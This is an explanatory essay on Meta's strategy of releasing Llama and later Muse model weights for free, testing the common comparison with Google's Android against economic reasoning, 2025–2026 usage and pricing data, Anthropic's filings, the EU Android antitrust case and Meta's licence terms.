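# Llama as the Android of AI: Meta's free models against closed rivals

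## What the comparison says and where it comes from

Llama is a family of artificial intelligence (AI) models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began to release in February 2023. Outsiders can download Llama and run it on their own computers without paying Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell access to their models and keep the models to themselves. Commentators often explain Meta's choice by comparing it with Google's earlier choice in smartphones. Google gives its Android operating system to phone makers, while Apple keeps its own system, iOS, for the iPhone. Google and Meta both make most of their money from advertising, so each can afford to give away something that a rival has to make money from.

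Meta has since moved on to a family of models called Muse. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta released one of them, Muse Glimmer, for download and promised to do the same with another, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta therefore still uses the strategy that people first compared with Android, but no longer under the Llama name.

### Models, weights and operating systems

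A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the predictions fit a huge collection of text. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, according to Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta's newest AI model to become the industry standard*. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and retrain it for a special purpose.

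An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download. A bank, for example, can run it on its own machines or pay another company, called a host, to run it. People can use a closed model only through its owner, either in an app such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed. The owner of a closed model can raise the price, alter the model or refuse a request, and the customer has no copy to fall back on. Meta calls Llama "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of that term, disputes the label because Meta's licence attaches conditions.

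An operating system is the software that runs a phone and supports its apps. Google made the core of Android open source, mostly under the Apache licence, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Android Will Be 100% Open Source* reported. That licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Samsung, Xiaomi and many other manufacturers make phones that run Android. Apple writes iOS for its own phones and doesn't license it to anyone else. Both systems are platforms, meaning products that other companies build their own products on, and a platform's owner has some control over what those companies can do.

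### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

On 23 July 2024, the day Llama 3.1 came out, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published a letter entitled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". The letter is Meta's main public case for giving the weights away. Zuckerberg does not mention Android in it. His precedent is Linux, a free operating system developed jointly by volunteers and programmers at many companies. The large technology companies each once had their own closed version of Unix, an older system. Linux first attracted developers because it was cheap and they could modify it, and it later overtook the closed versions in quality because so many people were improving it. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way. Semafor's *Meta releases its most powerful AI yet* (2024) likewise presented the release as a bet that Llama could become as important as Linux.

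Comparing Llama to Linux rather than Android changes what the argument can support. Android contains the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but Google runs Android and no single company runs Linux. The history of Linux is good evidence that open software can overtake closed software, but much weaker evidence that a company gains special power by releasing its work.

In the letter, Zuckerberg described building Meta's services "constrained by what Apple will let us build on their platforms" as a formative experience, and complained about Apple's fees, its rules and the features it had blocked. M.G. Siegler, in *Mark Zuckerberg's "Thoughts on Open Source AI"* (2024), was struck that Zuckerberg named Apple so directly but never mentioned OpenAI, the more obvious competitor.

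In the spring of 2025, Zuckerberg explained the history behind the complaint in *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, from Ben Thompson's technology newsletter Stratechery. Facebook had let other companies build games and apps inside its website since 2007, and by the time it went public in 2012 these accounted for about 20% of its business. Then its users moved to phones. Zuckerberg recalled that Apple told Facebook "You can't have a platform within a platform", and the business had little future after that. He said the legacy of mobile platforms was a large part of why Meta believed in building an open one.

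Thompson was not persuaded that the refusal had done harm. He had argued in 2013 that an advertising company is better off as an app, which can use the whole screen for its own purposes, than as a platform with duties to other developers. Zuckerberg replied that Facebook might have become what it became "and also done more". According to AppleInsider, Apple says its restrictions protect users' privacy and the integrity of the system. AppleInsider also pointed out that Meta still depends on iOS to reach its users. Releasing Llama does not change that. At most it protects Meta from a similar position in AI, where a few owners of closed models would decide what Meta could build. Despite the quarrel, when Meta opened a Muse model in 2026, it worked with Apple so that people could run the model locally, which surprised everyone, according to Stratechery.

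In the letter, Zuckerberg also answered the objection that Meta was giving an expensive technology to its competitors. He gave four reasons why this would not hurt Meta. First, Llama needed tools, efficiency improvements and chips suited to it, and these would not be developed around a model that only Meta used. Second, competition was so close that any one release gave away only a small lead. Third, Meta did not sell access to models, so free copies took no revenue from it. Fourth, Meta had benefited from earlier releases, especially the Open Compute Project, through which it published its server and data centre designs. Suppliers standardised on those designs, volumes rose and prices fell, and Zuckerberg put Meta's savings in the billions of dollars.

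Siegler thought the record of earlier projects was a much better argument than the closeness of the competition, which he expected to ease in time. But the parallel with servers is loose. Meta saves whenever the servers it buys get cheaper. Because it doesn't buy Llama, it saves there only if outsiders find cheaper ways to run the model that Meta can then use itself. Zuckerberg had expressed this hope three months earlier in an interview quoted in Stratechery's *Meta and Open*, saying that a 10% gain in efficiency would be worth billions on spending of tens of billions of dollars or more.

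A larger gap is that the four reasons explain why releasing a model costs Meta little once it has one, but not whether the model was worth training. Siegler noticed that Zuckerberg never said how Meta would make money from AI. In the 2025 interview, Zuckerberg said explicitly that Meta built Llama because it needed a model for its own services, and decided to release it afterwards. If that is right, releasing Llama costs Meta almost nothing extra. That would no longer hold if Meta's products could do as well with someone else's model, or if they came to need a model that Meta would rather keep to itself.

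Zuckerberg also made two forecasts. He expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025, which they were not. He also expected most developers to begin using mainly open models with Llama 3.1, but two years later Fortune described an American market "increasingly dominated" by closed ones. In 2025, he counted DeepSeek and other Chinese models towards the rise of open AI. Open models can therefore spread without Llama spreading, which makes their rise a weaker prediction for Meta than it sounds.

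### Who brought in Android

The parallel is older than the letter. An early and widely read version appeared in a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated inside the company in April 2023, warning that free models were overtaking both Google and OpenAI. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the memo the following month as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), with a note disagreeing with it, and Fortune (2023) identified the author. Meta had at first given Llama only to researchers, but someone leaked the weights in early March. Within weeks, outsiders had run the model on a laptop and built a chatbot on it, Vicuna, for about $300. Sernau concluded that Meta was the "one clear winner" because most of the new work used its design, so it could take the improvements straight into its products. He wrote that Google had profited in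 the same way from owning the ecosystems around Android and its Chrome browser, and he urged it to publish some small models of its own.

The Android comparison came up again once Meta began releasing Llama deliberately. In *Why Did Meta Open-Source Llama 2?*, Rickard grouped Llama 2 with Android and Chrome as examples of strategic open source, and listed weakening a competitor's position as one possible benefit of the strategy.

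The best-known analyst to use the parallel is probably Thompson, in April 2024, a week after Llama 3. He took his account of Android from a 2011 essay by the investor Bill Gurley. Gurley argued that Google wanted to make "any layer that lives between themselves and the consumer" free, so that nobody could come between Google and its search users. He said Google was not seeking a profit from Android itself. Economists would call a phone a complement to search, because each makes the other more valuable when people use them together, and a seller gains when its complements are cheap. Thompson noted that Google pays Apple around $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, which include about 30% of the world's smartphones. He reasoned that the bill would almost certainly be much higher without Android.

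Thompson, however, thought Open Compute was the best analogy for Llama. He applied the Android comparison more fully to Horizon OS, the headset operating system that Meta had just offered to other manufacturers. He argued that Meta had to win in headsets by having its system on the most devices, but that it would meet its goals in AI models "as long as a closed model doesn't win". Meta's business depended on people's time and attention, so it needed plenty of content to show them, and cheap models from anyone would help produce it.

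Thompson also disagreed with Zuckerberg's claim that in mobile "Apple's closed model won". He accepted this for revenue and profit, but argued that for a company trying to reach everybody, Android had won, because more people used it. In the interview that Thompson quoted, Zuckerberg named Google and Apple as the two "gatekeeper companies" of mobile. The Android comparison puts Meta in the position of Google, whose power over others Zuckerberg resents. That may be why his letter uses Linux as its model, although he did not say so.

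In the same week, Nandu Anilal wrote in *Why is Meta spending so much on Open Source AI?* that OpenAI was trying to build iOS and Meta was trying to build Android. The comparison rests on two scenarios. If models differ greatly and customers find it hard to switch, the companies that own the models make the profits, much as cloud computing providers do. The profits go instead to the companies with the best applications if customers can easily replace one model with another. Meta is an application company, so it should want the second scenario, and it can try to bring it about by giving away a good model. Anilal calls this commoditizing the models, which means making them so interchangeable that their price falls towards the cost of supplying them. He expected free access to reinforce this by bringing in developers whose tools would attract more developers.

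A commenter on the post raised the good objection that everyone can use a free model, so it might not help Meta's apps in particular. Anilal answered that Meta already had the audience. If AI did not set one company's product apart from another's, it would not give people a reason to leave Facebook or Instagram. This makes the strategy defensive, as Gurley says Android was, and it has the same limit. Meta gains from cheap models only while something other than AI keeps people's attention on its apps.

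Newspapers took up the parallel when the letter appeared. The NZ Herald reported that Meta lacked a large cloud business through which to sell AI and hoped instead that other companies would build on Llama. This would give Meta influence over much of the technology industry, much as Android gives Google influence over the mobile industry. The story seems to have come from The Washington Post. News Minimalist's *Meta launches Llama 3.1 AI model, rivals OpenAI, Google* (2024) credits the Post with a report of 23 July that has the same figure of 300 million downloads and the same worries about criminals and geopolitical rivals. The NZ Herald's story also gives Zuckerberg's own comparison of closed AI models with Apple's rules for app developers, but the comparison with Android came from the reporters.

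In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, said that it also aimed to make its Qwen models the "Android" of the AI era. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* gives the speech in full. Alibaba rents out computing power, which people need to run free models, so the reasoning about complements applies to Alibaba at least as well as to Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 Qwen models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, well ahead of Meta's.

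### Three claims in one comparison

People who call Llama the Android of AI may be claiming any of three things, and each could be true without the others.

One claim is that a free model lowers the prices rivals can charge. Sernau asked who would pay for a restricted Google product when a free one of similar quality was available. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* made the same point in July 2024 about the $20 monthly subscriptions that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were selling when the leading models had become hard to tell apart. The claim depends on Anilal's conditions that the models are close substitutes and that customers can switch between them cheaply.

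Another claim is that a company that gives away its software gains control over the developers who build on it. This claim appears in the newspaper version and in Sernau's remarks about owning the ecosystem. Thompson's account of Meta's interests does not depend on it. If developers leave Llama for Qwen, closed models still face a free competitor and Meta still gets its cheap supply of AI, but any influence over developers passes to Alibaba.

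The remaining claim is that the company giving away the software can keep it up to date. Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that Llama would have to be competitive and open "generation after generation" to become the standard. In the memo that Patel and Ahmad published, Sernau had expected the upkeep to be cheap, because outsiders could add improvements for about $100 at a time and nobody would need to train a large model from scratch very often. Two years later, Zuckerberg told Stratechery that he expected training runs to use gigawatt clusters within a couple of years, and that he was planning Meta's finances assuming it would pay for its own.

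## How a free model can lower a rival's price

*Strategy Letter V*, a 2002 essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky on his site Joel on Software, is the usual starting point for explaining why a company would pay to develop software and then give it away. Spolsky starts from the rule that demand for a product rises when its complements become cheaper. In one of his examples, cheaper flights to Miami bring more guests to the city's hotels.

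Companies therefore have a reason to commoditize their complements, and Spolsky gives Microsoft as an example. When IBM licensed an operating system from Microsoft for its personal computer, Microsoft took care not to make the licence exclusive, which let it sell the same system to Compaq and hundreds of other makers of compatible machines. Competition among them lowered the price of computers, so more people bought one, and every computer needed an operating system. Gwern, in *Laws of Tech*, thinks Spolsky probably got the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, who later became Google's chief economist.

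Spolsky added that even free software is hard to turn into a commodity because people have to give up what they are used to, a limit that matters a great deal for AI. He could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and it worked at once, but he wouldn't switch to Mozilla's free web browser, which he otherwise liked, because he was too used to one keyboard shortcut.

### Phones for Google, models for Meta

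Google fits the argument well because cheaper phones bring more searches and more advertising. The people who buy phones also do the searching, and lower phone prices rarely make them search less.

The connection is less direct for Meta, since Instagram users don't buy language models. Cheap models help Meta mainly by adding to the material on its apps, as Thompson argued. An advertiser, for example, can produce fifty versions of an ad instead of two. Meta earns more only if the extra material holds people's attention longer or makes the ads work better.

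A free model can also hurt Meta, because cheap models lower the cost of running every chatbot, and someone who spends an hour talking to a chatbot may spend an hour less on Facebook. Spolsky described a similar mistake by Sun Microsystems, which sold computers but made them easier to replace by promoting Java, a programming language whose programs would run on any make of computer. Anilal's answer is that Meta already has the audience. That argument is stronger against chatbots that are all much alike than against a new kind of app that people prefer to a social feed.

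A model is both a complement and a potential rival for Meta, in a way that a phone never was for Google. But withholding Llama would not stop a start-up from competing with Instagram, because the start-up could rent a closed model or download Alibaba's Qwen instead. For the same reason, Meta gets little extra benefit from releasing Llama when other good models are already free.

### A worked example

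Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one, and usually quote prices per million tokens. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open model costs $2 per million tokens to run, including a normal return on the computers. Any company with suitable hardware can host it without paying for the weights. A host that charges $3 loses customers to one that charges $2.50, and hosts keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $2.

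Now suppose a closed seller has a better model. The most it can charge a given buyer is

*p* = *c* + *q*

where *c* is the price of the open model and *q* is what the buyer will pay for the better quality. A law firm that fears mistakes might value the difference at $4, and would pay up to $6. A shop that only wants to sort customers' emails might value it at 50 cents, and would pay up to $2.50. If the closed model costs $2.20 to run, its owner can earn $3.80 per million tokens from the law firm and 30 cents from the shop, and has to recover the cost of training out of that. An existing customer may pay somewhat more, because moving has a cost too. If the shop would have to rewrite and retest its instructions at a cost equal to $1 per million tokens, the seller could charge it $3.50 before it left.

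A free model therefore puts strong pressure on a closed seller's prices when customers see little difference in quality, and hardly any when they see a large one. It cannot push prices all the way to zero, because every answer uses chips and electricity. A phone maker, by contrast, can install Android on another million phones without paying for the copies, so *c* is close to zero, and a rival operating system that charges a licence fee has to justify the whole fee by being better.

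The free model puts no pressure on a closed seller that can run an equally good model for $1.50 because it has better chips or a more efficient design. That seller can undercut every host of the open model and still make money.

### What Android did to its rivals

When the first Android phone went on sale in October 2008, a manufacturer without its own operating system could license Windows Mobile or Symbian, typically for several dollars a phone or more. Nokia, the largest shareholder in Symbian's developer, had announced in June 2008 that it would buy out its partners and make the system royalty-free. Microsoft kept charging for Windows until April 2014, when it dropped the fee for phones and small tablets. According to the research firm Gartner, Symbian ran on about 47% of the smartphones sold in 2009, Windows Mobile on 9% and Android on 4%. In the last quarter of 2012, Android had about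 70%, Microsoft 3% and Symbian 1%.

Under the formula, a licence fee falls to zero when the free product is at least as good. But price doesn't fully explain the collapse of Symbian, which Nokia had stopped charging for, or of BlackBerry, whose owner sold its own phones and did not depend on licence fees. Both were slow to match the touchscreens and app stores that Apple had made popular, while Android offered manufacturers a system that was modern as well as free.

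Apple fared very differently. Its share of phones stayed far below Android's, but the research firm Counterpoint estimated that in 2022 Apple made 18% of the world's handsets and earned 85% of the industry's operating profit. In 2021, people spent about $85 billion in Apple's App Store and $48 billion in Google's, according to the data company Sensor Tower. These figures exclude the other Android stores that people use in China. The average price of an iPhone rose from about $600 in Apple's 2013 financial year to nearly $800 in the summer of 2018, shortly before Apple stopped publishing unit sales.

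Android thus commoditized operating systems that manufacturers paid for. It also largely commoditized the phones of the manufacturers that adopted it, because they had trouble standing out when they all ran the same software. It did not commoditize the iPhone. Apple might have charged more without Android, but enough buyers valued what made the iPhone different that its profits stayed large. Android still served Google's purpose, which was to give many people a cheap way to search and did not depend on hurting Apple. To ruin OpenAI or Anthropic, Llama would have to do more harm to them than Android did to Apple.

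### Open models in 2025: cheap and little used

A year after Zuckerberg's letter, open models were much cheaper than closed ones, but most paying customers still avoided them. The best evidence comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market for such requests. For each model, Nagle and Yue collected daily use and prices from May to September 2025, took the lowest price any host charged, and matched the model to its scores on standard tests.

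Open models handled about 21% of the tokens and brought in 4% of the revenue. Weighted by use, the average price of a million tokens was $1.86 from a closed model and $0.23 from an open one. The hosting market looked much like the worked example. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five outlets sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

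Quality did not obviously explain the difference in price. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on average, again weighted by use. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA and on a programming test for about a tenth of the price, but people used GPT-4.1 far more. Holding price and test scores constant, Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than similar closed ones. The estimates lost statistical significance when the analysis let the effect of test scores differ between open and closed models.

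Finally, they simulated what would happen if customers switched from every closed model that had a better and cheaper open alternative. Average prices fell by about 70%. In a market estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025, that would save customers $24.8 billion. Other estimates of the market's size and of how much customers could switch put the saving between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

The calculation behind the $24.8 billion gives no value to anything the tests miss, such as reliability, legal accountability or the work of switching models, so the sum is not all waste. A customer who pays $6 when a $2 model scores as well on a test may be paying for something the test missed. Nagle and Yue accept this and describe the sum as the value that customers implicitly place on such factors, plus what they lose through habit and poor information. Some of the companies they spoke to believed, for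 instance, that using an open model would expose their data to competitors. In terms of the formula, *q* and the cost of switching were much larger in 2025 than the test scores implied.

Nagle and Yue also calculated how much more users of open models would have paid if those models had not existed. The extra spending came to only 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue, because closed sellers already had cheap small models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, that could do the same work. The calculation keeps closed sellers' prices as they were, so it doesn't measure whether free models lowered those prices. Google might have charged more for Flash Lite if nobody had been offering DeepSeek. Nagle and Yue think open models "likely" hold closed prices down, but they did not test this.

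### The shift in 2026

Customers moved quickly towards open models in 2026. Vercel, which runs websites and apps for other businesses, publishes monthly figures from its AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives the figures for April to July, and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) gives those for August.

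| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The share of tokens had passed 70% by October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). On OpenRouter, open models handled a fifth of the tokens in mid-2025. Tunguz, an investor who writes about software, has since put their share there at 69.1%.

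The August figures imply that an average token from a closed model cost almost eight times as much as one from an open model, about the same ratio as on OpenRouter a year earlier. Much of the open models' volume came from very cheap ones. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price and handled nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens in July. The price difference was smaller among the strongest models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in September the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on a combined index of tests and cost 60% as much.

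DeepSeek took most of its new volume from Google. In April Google handled nearly 40% of the gateway's tokens and DeepSeek less than 1%. By July Google's share had fallen to 11% and DeepSeek's had risen to a quarter. The change was greatest in personal assistants for consumers, where one cheap model can often replace another. Anthropic lost very little. In July it received 65% of all spending while handling 30% of the tokens, and its average price was 4.4 times that of the other companies, up from 3.4 times in June. In programming, the largest use, Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending, while DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens.

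This looks much like the phone market, with the free product spreading at the cheap end and an expensive closed one keeping most of the money. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, compares the leading closed companies to a mix of Apple and Microsoft. It expects open models to create more value in total, but expects that value to be spread over many firms. That would suit a company like Meta, which wants cheap AI to be plentiful and doesn't need to collect the revenue itself.

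The division may not last. Two open models from mid-2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, can do the kind of long tasks that customers previously gave to closed models. They accounted for all of July's rise in open models' share of spending, at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Android phones also became good and expensive without taking away Apple's profits, but a company can switch models more easily than a person can replace a phone and all its apps. Vercel says that switching takes one line of code on its gateway, and three-quarters of the larger customers changed at least a tenth of their mix of models in July. Someone still has to check that the new model does the work properly.

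### What the closed sellers earned

Anthropic's accounts show that cheap alternatives had done little damage to its sales by the autumn. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its public share sale, left out the third quarter, but an amended version added it a week later. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for the quarter. Anthropic had taken in $11.6 billion in the previous three months, and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, 13 times the total for the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026). Most of the third-quarter revenue came from customers who pay by the token, according to *Behind Anthropic's 1,127%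 revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026). These are the customers who could most easily switch to an open model.

The filing suggests some pressure on prices. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, roughly a tenth less than it would have risen otherwise. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have prompted the reductions, but those competitors include OpenAI and Google as well as the makers of open models. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed this mainly on computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year deals, and its accounts also included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Anthropic was buying the expensive extra capacity to keep up with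 demand, so free models had not yet taken away its customers.

### How much of the fall in prices is due to free weights

Free weights can explain only part of the steep fall in the price of a given level of ability. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5, the original model behind ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Both prices were for closed models, the first from OpenAI and the second from Google. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, according to the same report, which would only have halved the price over that period. Most of the rest of the fall must have come from smaller, more efficient models and from sellers accepting lower margins.

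Free weights may have contributed to both. Researchers can study an open model and publish improvements that closed companies then use, and a seller may cut its price because it expects customers to leave for an open model. But closed companies would also have competed with each other, and one price series can't separate these causes. A better test would be whether, just after the release of a strong open model, the closed models closest to it in quality became cheaper than the rest. Neither Nagle and Yue nor Vercel made that comparison.

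The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July because customers moved to cheaper models, not because sellers cut their prices. If customers had kept June's mix of models, the average would hardly have changed. Some of the cheaper models were closed. OpenAI's tokens cost 42% less on average than in June because GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family, accounted for 85% of the company's added volume. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the gateway's average price fell by another 23.2% in August, when open models first passed half of the volume.

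In July, at least, free models saved money mostly for the customers who used them. They did much less for customers who stayed with an expensive closed model, but to weaken a rival such as Anthropic, a free model would have to lower the price those customers pay. List prices may understate the pressure on prices, because Vercel values every request at the published price and so misses private discounts like those in Anthropic's filing.

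### Did most developers turn to open models?

Zuckerberg's forecast that most developers would begin to use mainly open models was wrong for 2025, when closed models still handled four-fifths of the tokens on OpenRouter. By late 2026 it looked much better measured by tokens, but the forecast was about developers, and a few companies with busy apps can account for many tokens. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reported that in June, when open models handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers was running any open model in a finished product. That proportion has probably risen since, but it would have had to quadruple to reach half.

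Both gateways also attract developers who want to compare models and switch between them, so their figures may overstate the use of open models elsewhere. But the figures also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines. Most developers may eventually rely on open models, but little of the growth on Vercel's gateway can be credited to Llama. Vercel's July figures for open models count only the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai.

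## What the giver still controls after release

Google gave away Android's code but kept control of the apps that made an Android phone worth buying. People who expect Meta to gain influence through free models are usually thinking of this arrangement, but Llama has no equivalent for much of it.

### How Google kept control of Android

When Google finishes a new version of Android, it publishes the source code, and anyone may build an altered system, called a fork, from it. The code covers a phone's basic functions but doesn't include Google's own apps and services, such as the Play Store, Search, Maps and Chrome. A manufacturer has to sign contracts with Google to install those. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) explains that manufacturers considered the Play Store a "must-have" because buyers expected to find it on a new phone and could not lawfully download it themselves.

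Google used this need to win other concessions. It offered the apps as a bundle, so a manufacturer that wanted the Play Store had to install Search and Chrome too. The manufacturer also had to promise not to sell any device running a fork that Google hadn't approved. A company with thirty Android phones could lose the Play Store on all of them by selling one tablet with a fork. The European Commission found evidence that this restriction stopped several large manufacturers from selling devices with Fire OS, Amazon's version of Android. Google also shared advertising revenue with some of the largest manufacturers and network operators if they installed no rival search service across an agreed range of devices.

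These contracts once worked against Alibaba, which now wants its Qwen models to be the Android of AI. In 2012 Acer cancelled the launch of a phone that used Alibaba's Aliyun operating system. Alibaba said Google had threatened to stop working with Acer on Android, and Google said Aliyun was an incompatible version of Android.

Over the years, Google also moved functions that many apps rely on, such as notifications and location, into a closed component called Google Play Services. Apps that use it often don't work properly on a fork. Huawei lost access to Play Services for its new phones in 2019, when American sanctions stopped Google from supplying them. Huawei could still use the open code, but over the next two years its sales abroad fell well below their 2018 level. Its sales rose in China, where phones don't carry Google's apps.

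### The European case

In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. It found that Google, which had more than 95% of the market outside China for phone operating systems that manufacturers can license, had used its Android contracts to protect its search engine. The Commission ruled against tying Search and Chrome to the Play Store, paying for exclusivity and banning forks. It did not object to Google owning Android or publishing the code.

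Part of the evidence was that in 2016 Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android devices, which came with its search app, but less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of preinstalling an app, because people who bought Windows phones may have already preferred Microsoft's products. But the gap is very large, and Google failed to persuade the courts that users' preferences or the quality of its services alone explained it.

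In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the finding on revenue sharing, upheld the rest and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026, ending the case (*Google Android*, 2026). Google still says that Android offers choice, according to Horne's *Google loses final fight over $4.7 billion Android antitrust fine* (2026).

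Google had argued that the Commission should have asked whether Google could have kept Android free without these conditions. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026) explain in *Google Android, the Final Chapter* that the court decided the Commission did not have to. They add that Google described the conditions as a non-monetary payment for its apps. Manufacturers therefore gave Google space on their phones in return for "free" Android. After the 2018 decision, Google let manufacturers in Europe sell devices running Android forks as well, and began charging them for the Play Store and related apps. Press reports at the time put the fee at up to $40 a device.

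### What Meta's licences require

Llama has no equivalent of the Play Store, because a company that has downloaded the weights needs nothing more from Meta. Meta also lets people alter the model and share their versions, and they have done so tens of thousands of times. Meta's formal control comes from the licence.

The Llama 2 licence of July 2023 was the first to allow commercial use, except by companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Those companies had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which it could refuse for any reason. The limit covered Google, Apple and TikTok's owner ByteDance, but also Snap, a far smaller company whose app had about 750 million users. A start-up that passed 700 million users later could keep using the version it had.

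The threshold survived in later versions while other terms changed. Llama 2's licence forbade anyone to use its output to improve a competing language model. Llama 3.1's licence dropped that ban but required developers who published a model trained on Llama's output to start the model's name with "Llama". Llama 4's licence gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, although they could use products that others had built with it. A policy attached to the licences also bars certain uses, including military ones. Meta can exempt users from this policy, as it did for American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024.

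In 2026 Meta released two models under very different licences. Muse Glimmer, a small model designed to run on a personal computer, uses Apache 2.0, Android's main licence, according to Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing models. Baseten, which hosts models, notes that a usage policy also applies to Glimmer. The much larger Muse Spark Open has its own Muse Model License. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), gives no figure and mentions only "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing.

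| Model | Who needs a separate deal | Label or name | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Copyright notice | Use policy; no training of competing language models on its output |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | The same | "Built with Llama"; names of derived models start with "Llama" | Use policy |
| Llama 4 (2025) | The same | The same | Use policy; no rights for people or companies based in the EU |
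| Muse Glimmer (2026) | Nobody | Apache notices | Use policy |
| Muse Spark Open (2026) | Hosts with over $20 million in revenue, as reported | "Built with Muse Spark Open" | No military or critical infrastructure uses |

The Llama threshold kept Meta's largest competitors from using the model without permission, even inside their own products. The terms Riley reports target resellers instead. A developer can adapt Muse Spark Open or build it into an app without paying, but a fairly small hosting company has to negotiate. The licence also applies to repackaged copies, such as Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a version converted for running the model locally.

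Meta had wanted a share of hosts' revenue since at least July 2023, when Zuckerberg told investors that large cloud companies reselling Llama should pay Meta part of what they earned from it. A court filing in 2025 showed that Meta had such agreements with some hosts. The new threshold extends the demand to smaller, specialized hosts. Meta lists Fireworks AI, Together AI and Nebius among the companies offering Muse Spark Open from the first day. All three earn far more than $20 million a year, so they presumably have agreements with Meta.

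Chinese developers had already made the same change. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* ("Open-source models don't want everyone to use them for free", 2026) describes the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has a $20 million revenue threshold for hosts. The threshold counts the whole company's revenue, not just what it earns from Kimi, so a large cloud company needs a deal before it sells any access to the model, while a start-up that makes $19 million entirely from selling access to models is exempt. MiniMax put a $20 million threshold on its M3 model. Alibaba restricted its largest Qwen3.8 model but left a smaller one under Apache 2.0, much as Meta did with Glimmer.

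These fees weaken the pressure on closed sellers' prices. Huxiu reports that Moonshot has discussed taking up to 30% of revenue from hosts such as DigitalOcean and Microsoft. In the earlier example, a host could run an open model for $2 per million tokens. If it owed 30% of its revenue to the model's developer, it would have to charge at least $2.86 to break even, and a closed seller could raise its price by 86 cents without losing customers. DeepSeek still lets anyone host its V4-Pro model without a fee, which limits what Meta or Moonshot can charge.

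Google shared its revenue with companies that distributed Android. Meta wants a share of the revenue of companies that distribute Muse Spark Open, because a copy running on someone else's servers brings Meta no searches or advertising.

### The dispute over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative's 1998 definition of open source software bars licences from discriminating against persons or groups, or against fields of use. Llama's threshold for large companies breaks the first rule, and its use policy breaks the second. Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's director at the time, raised both objections within days of Llama 2's release.

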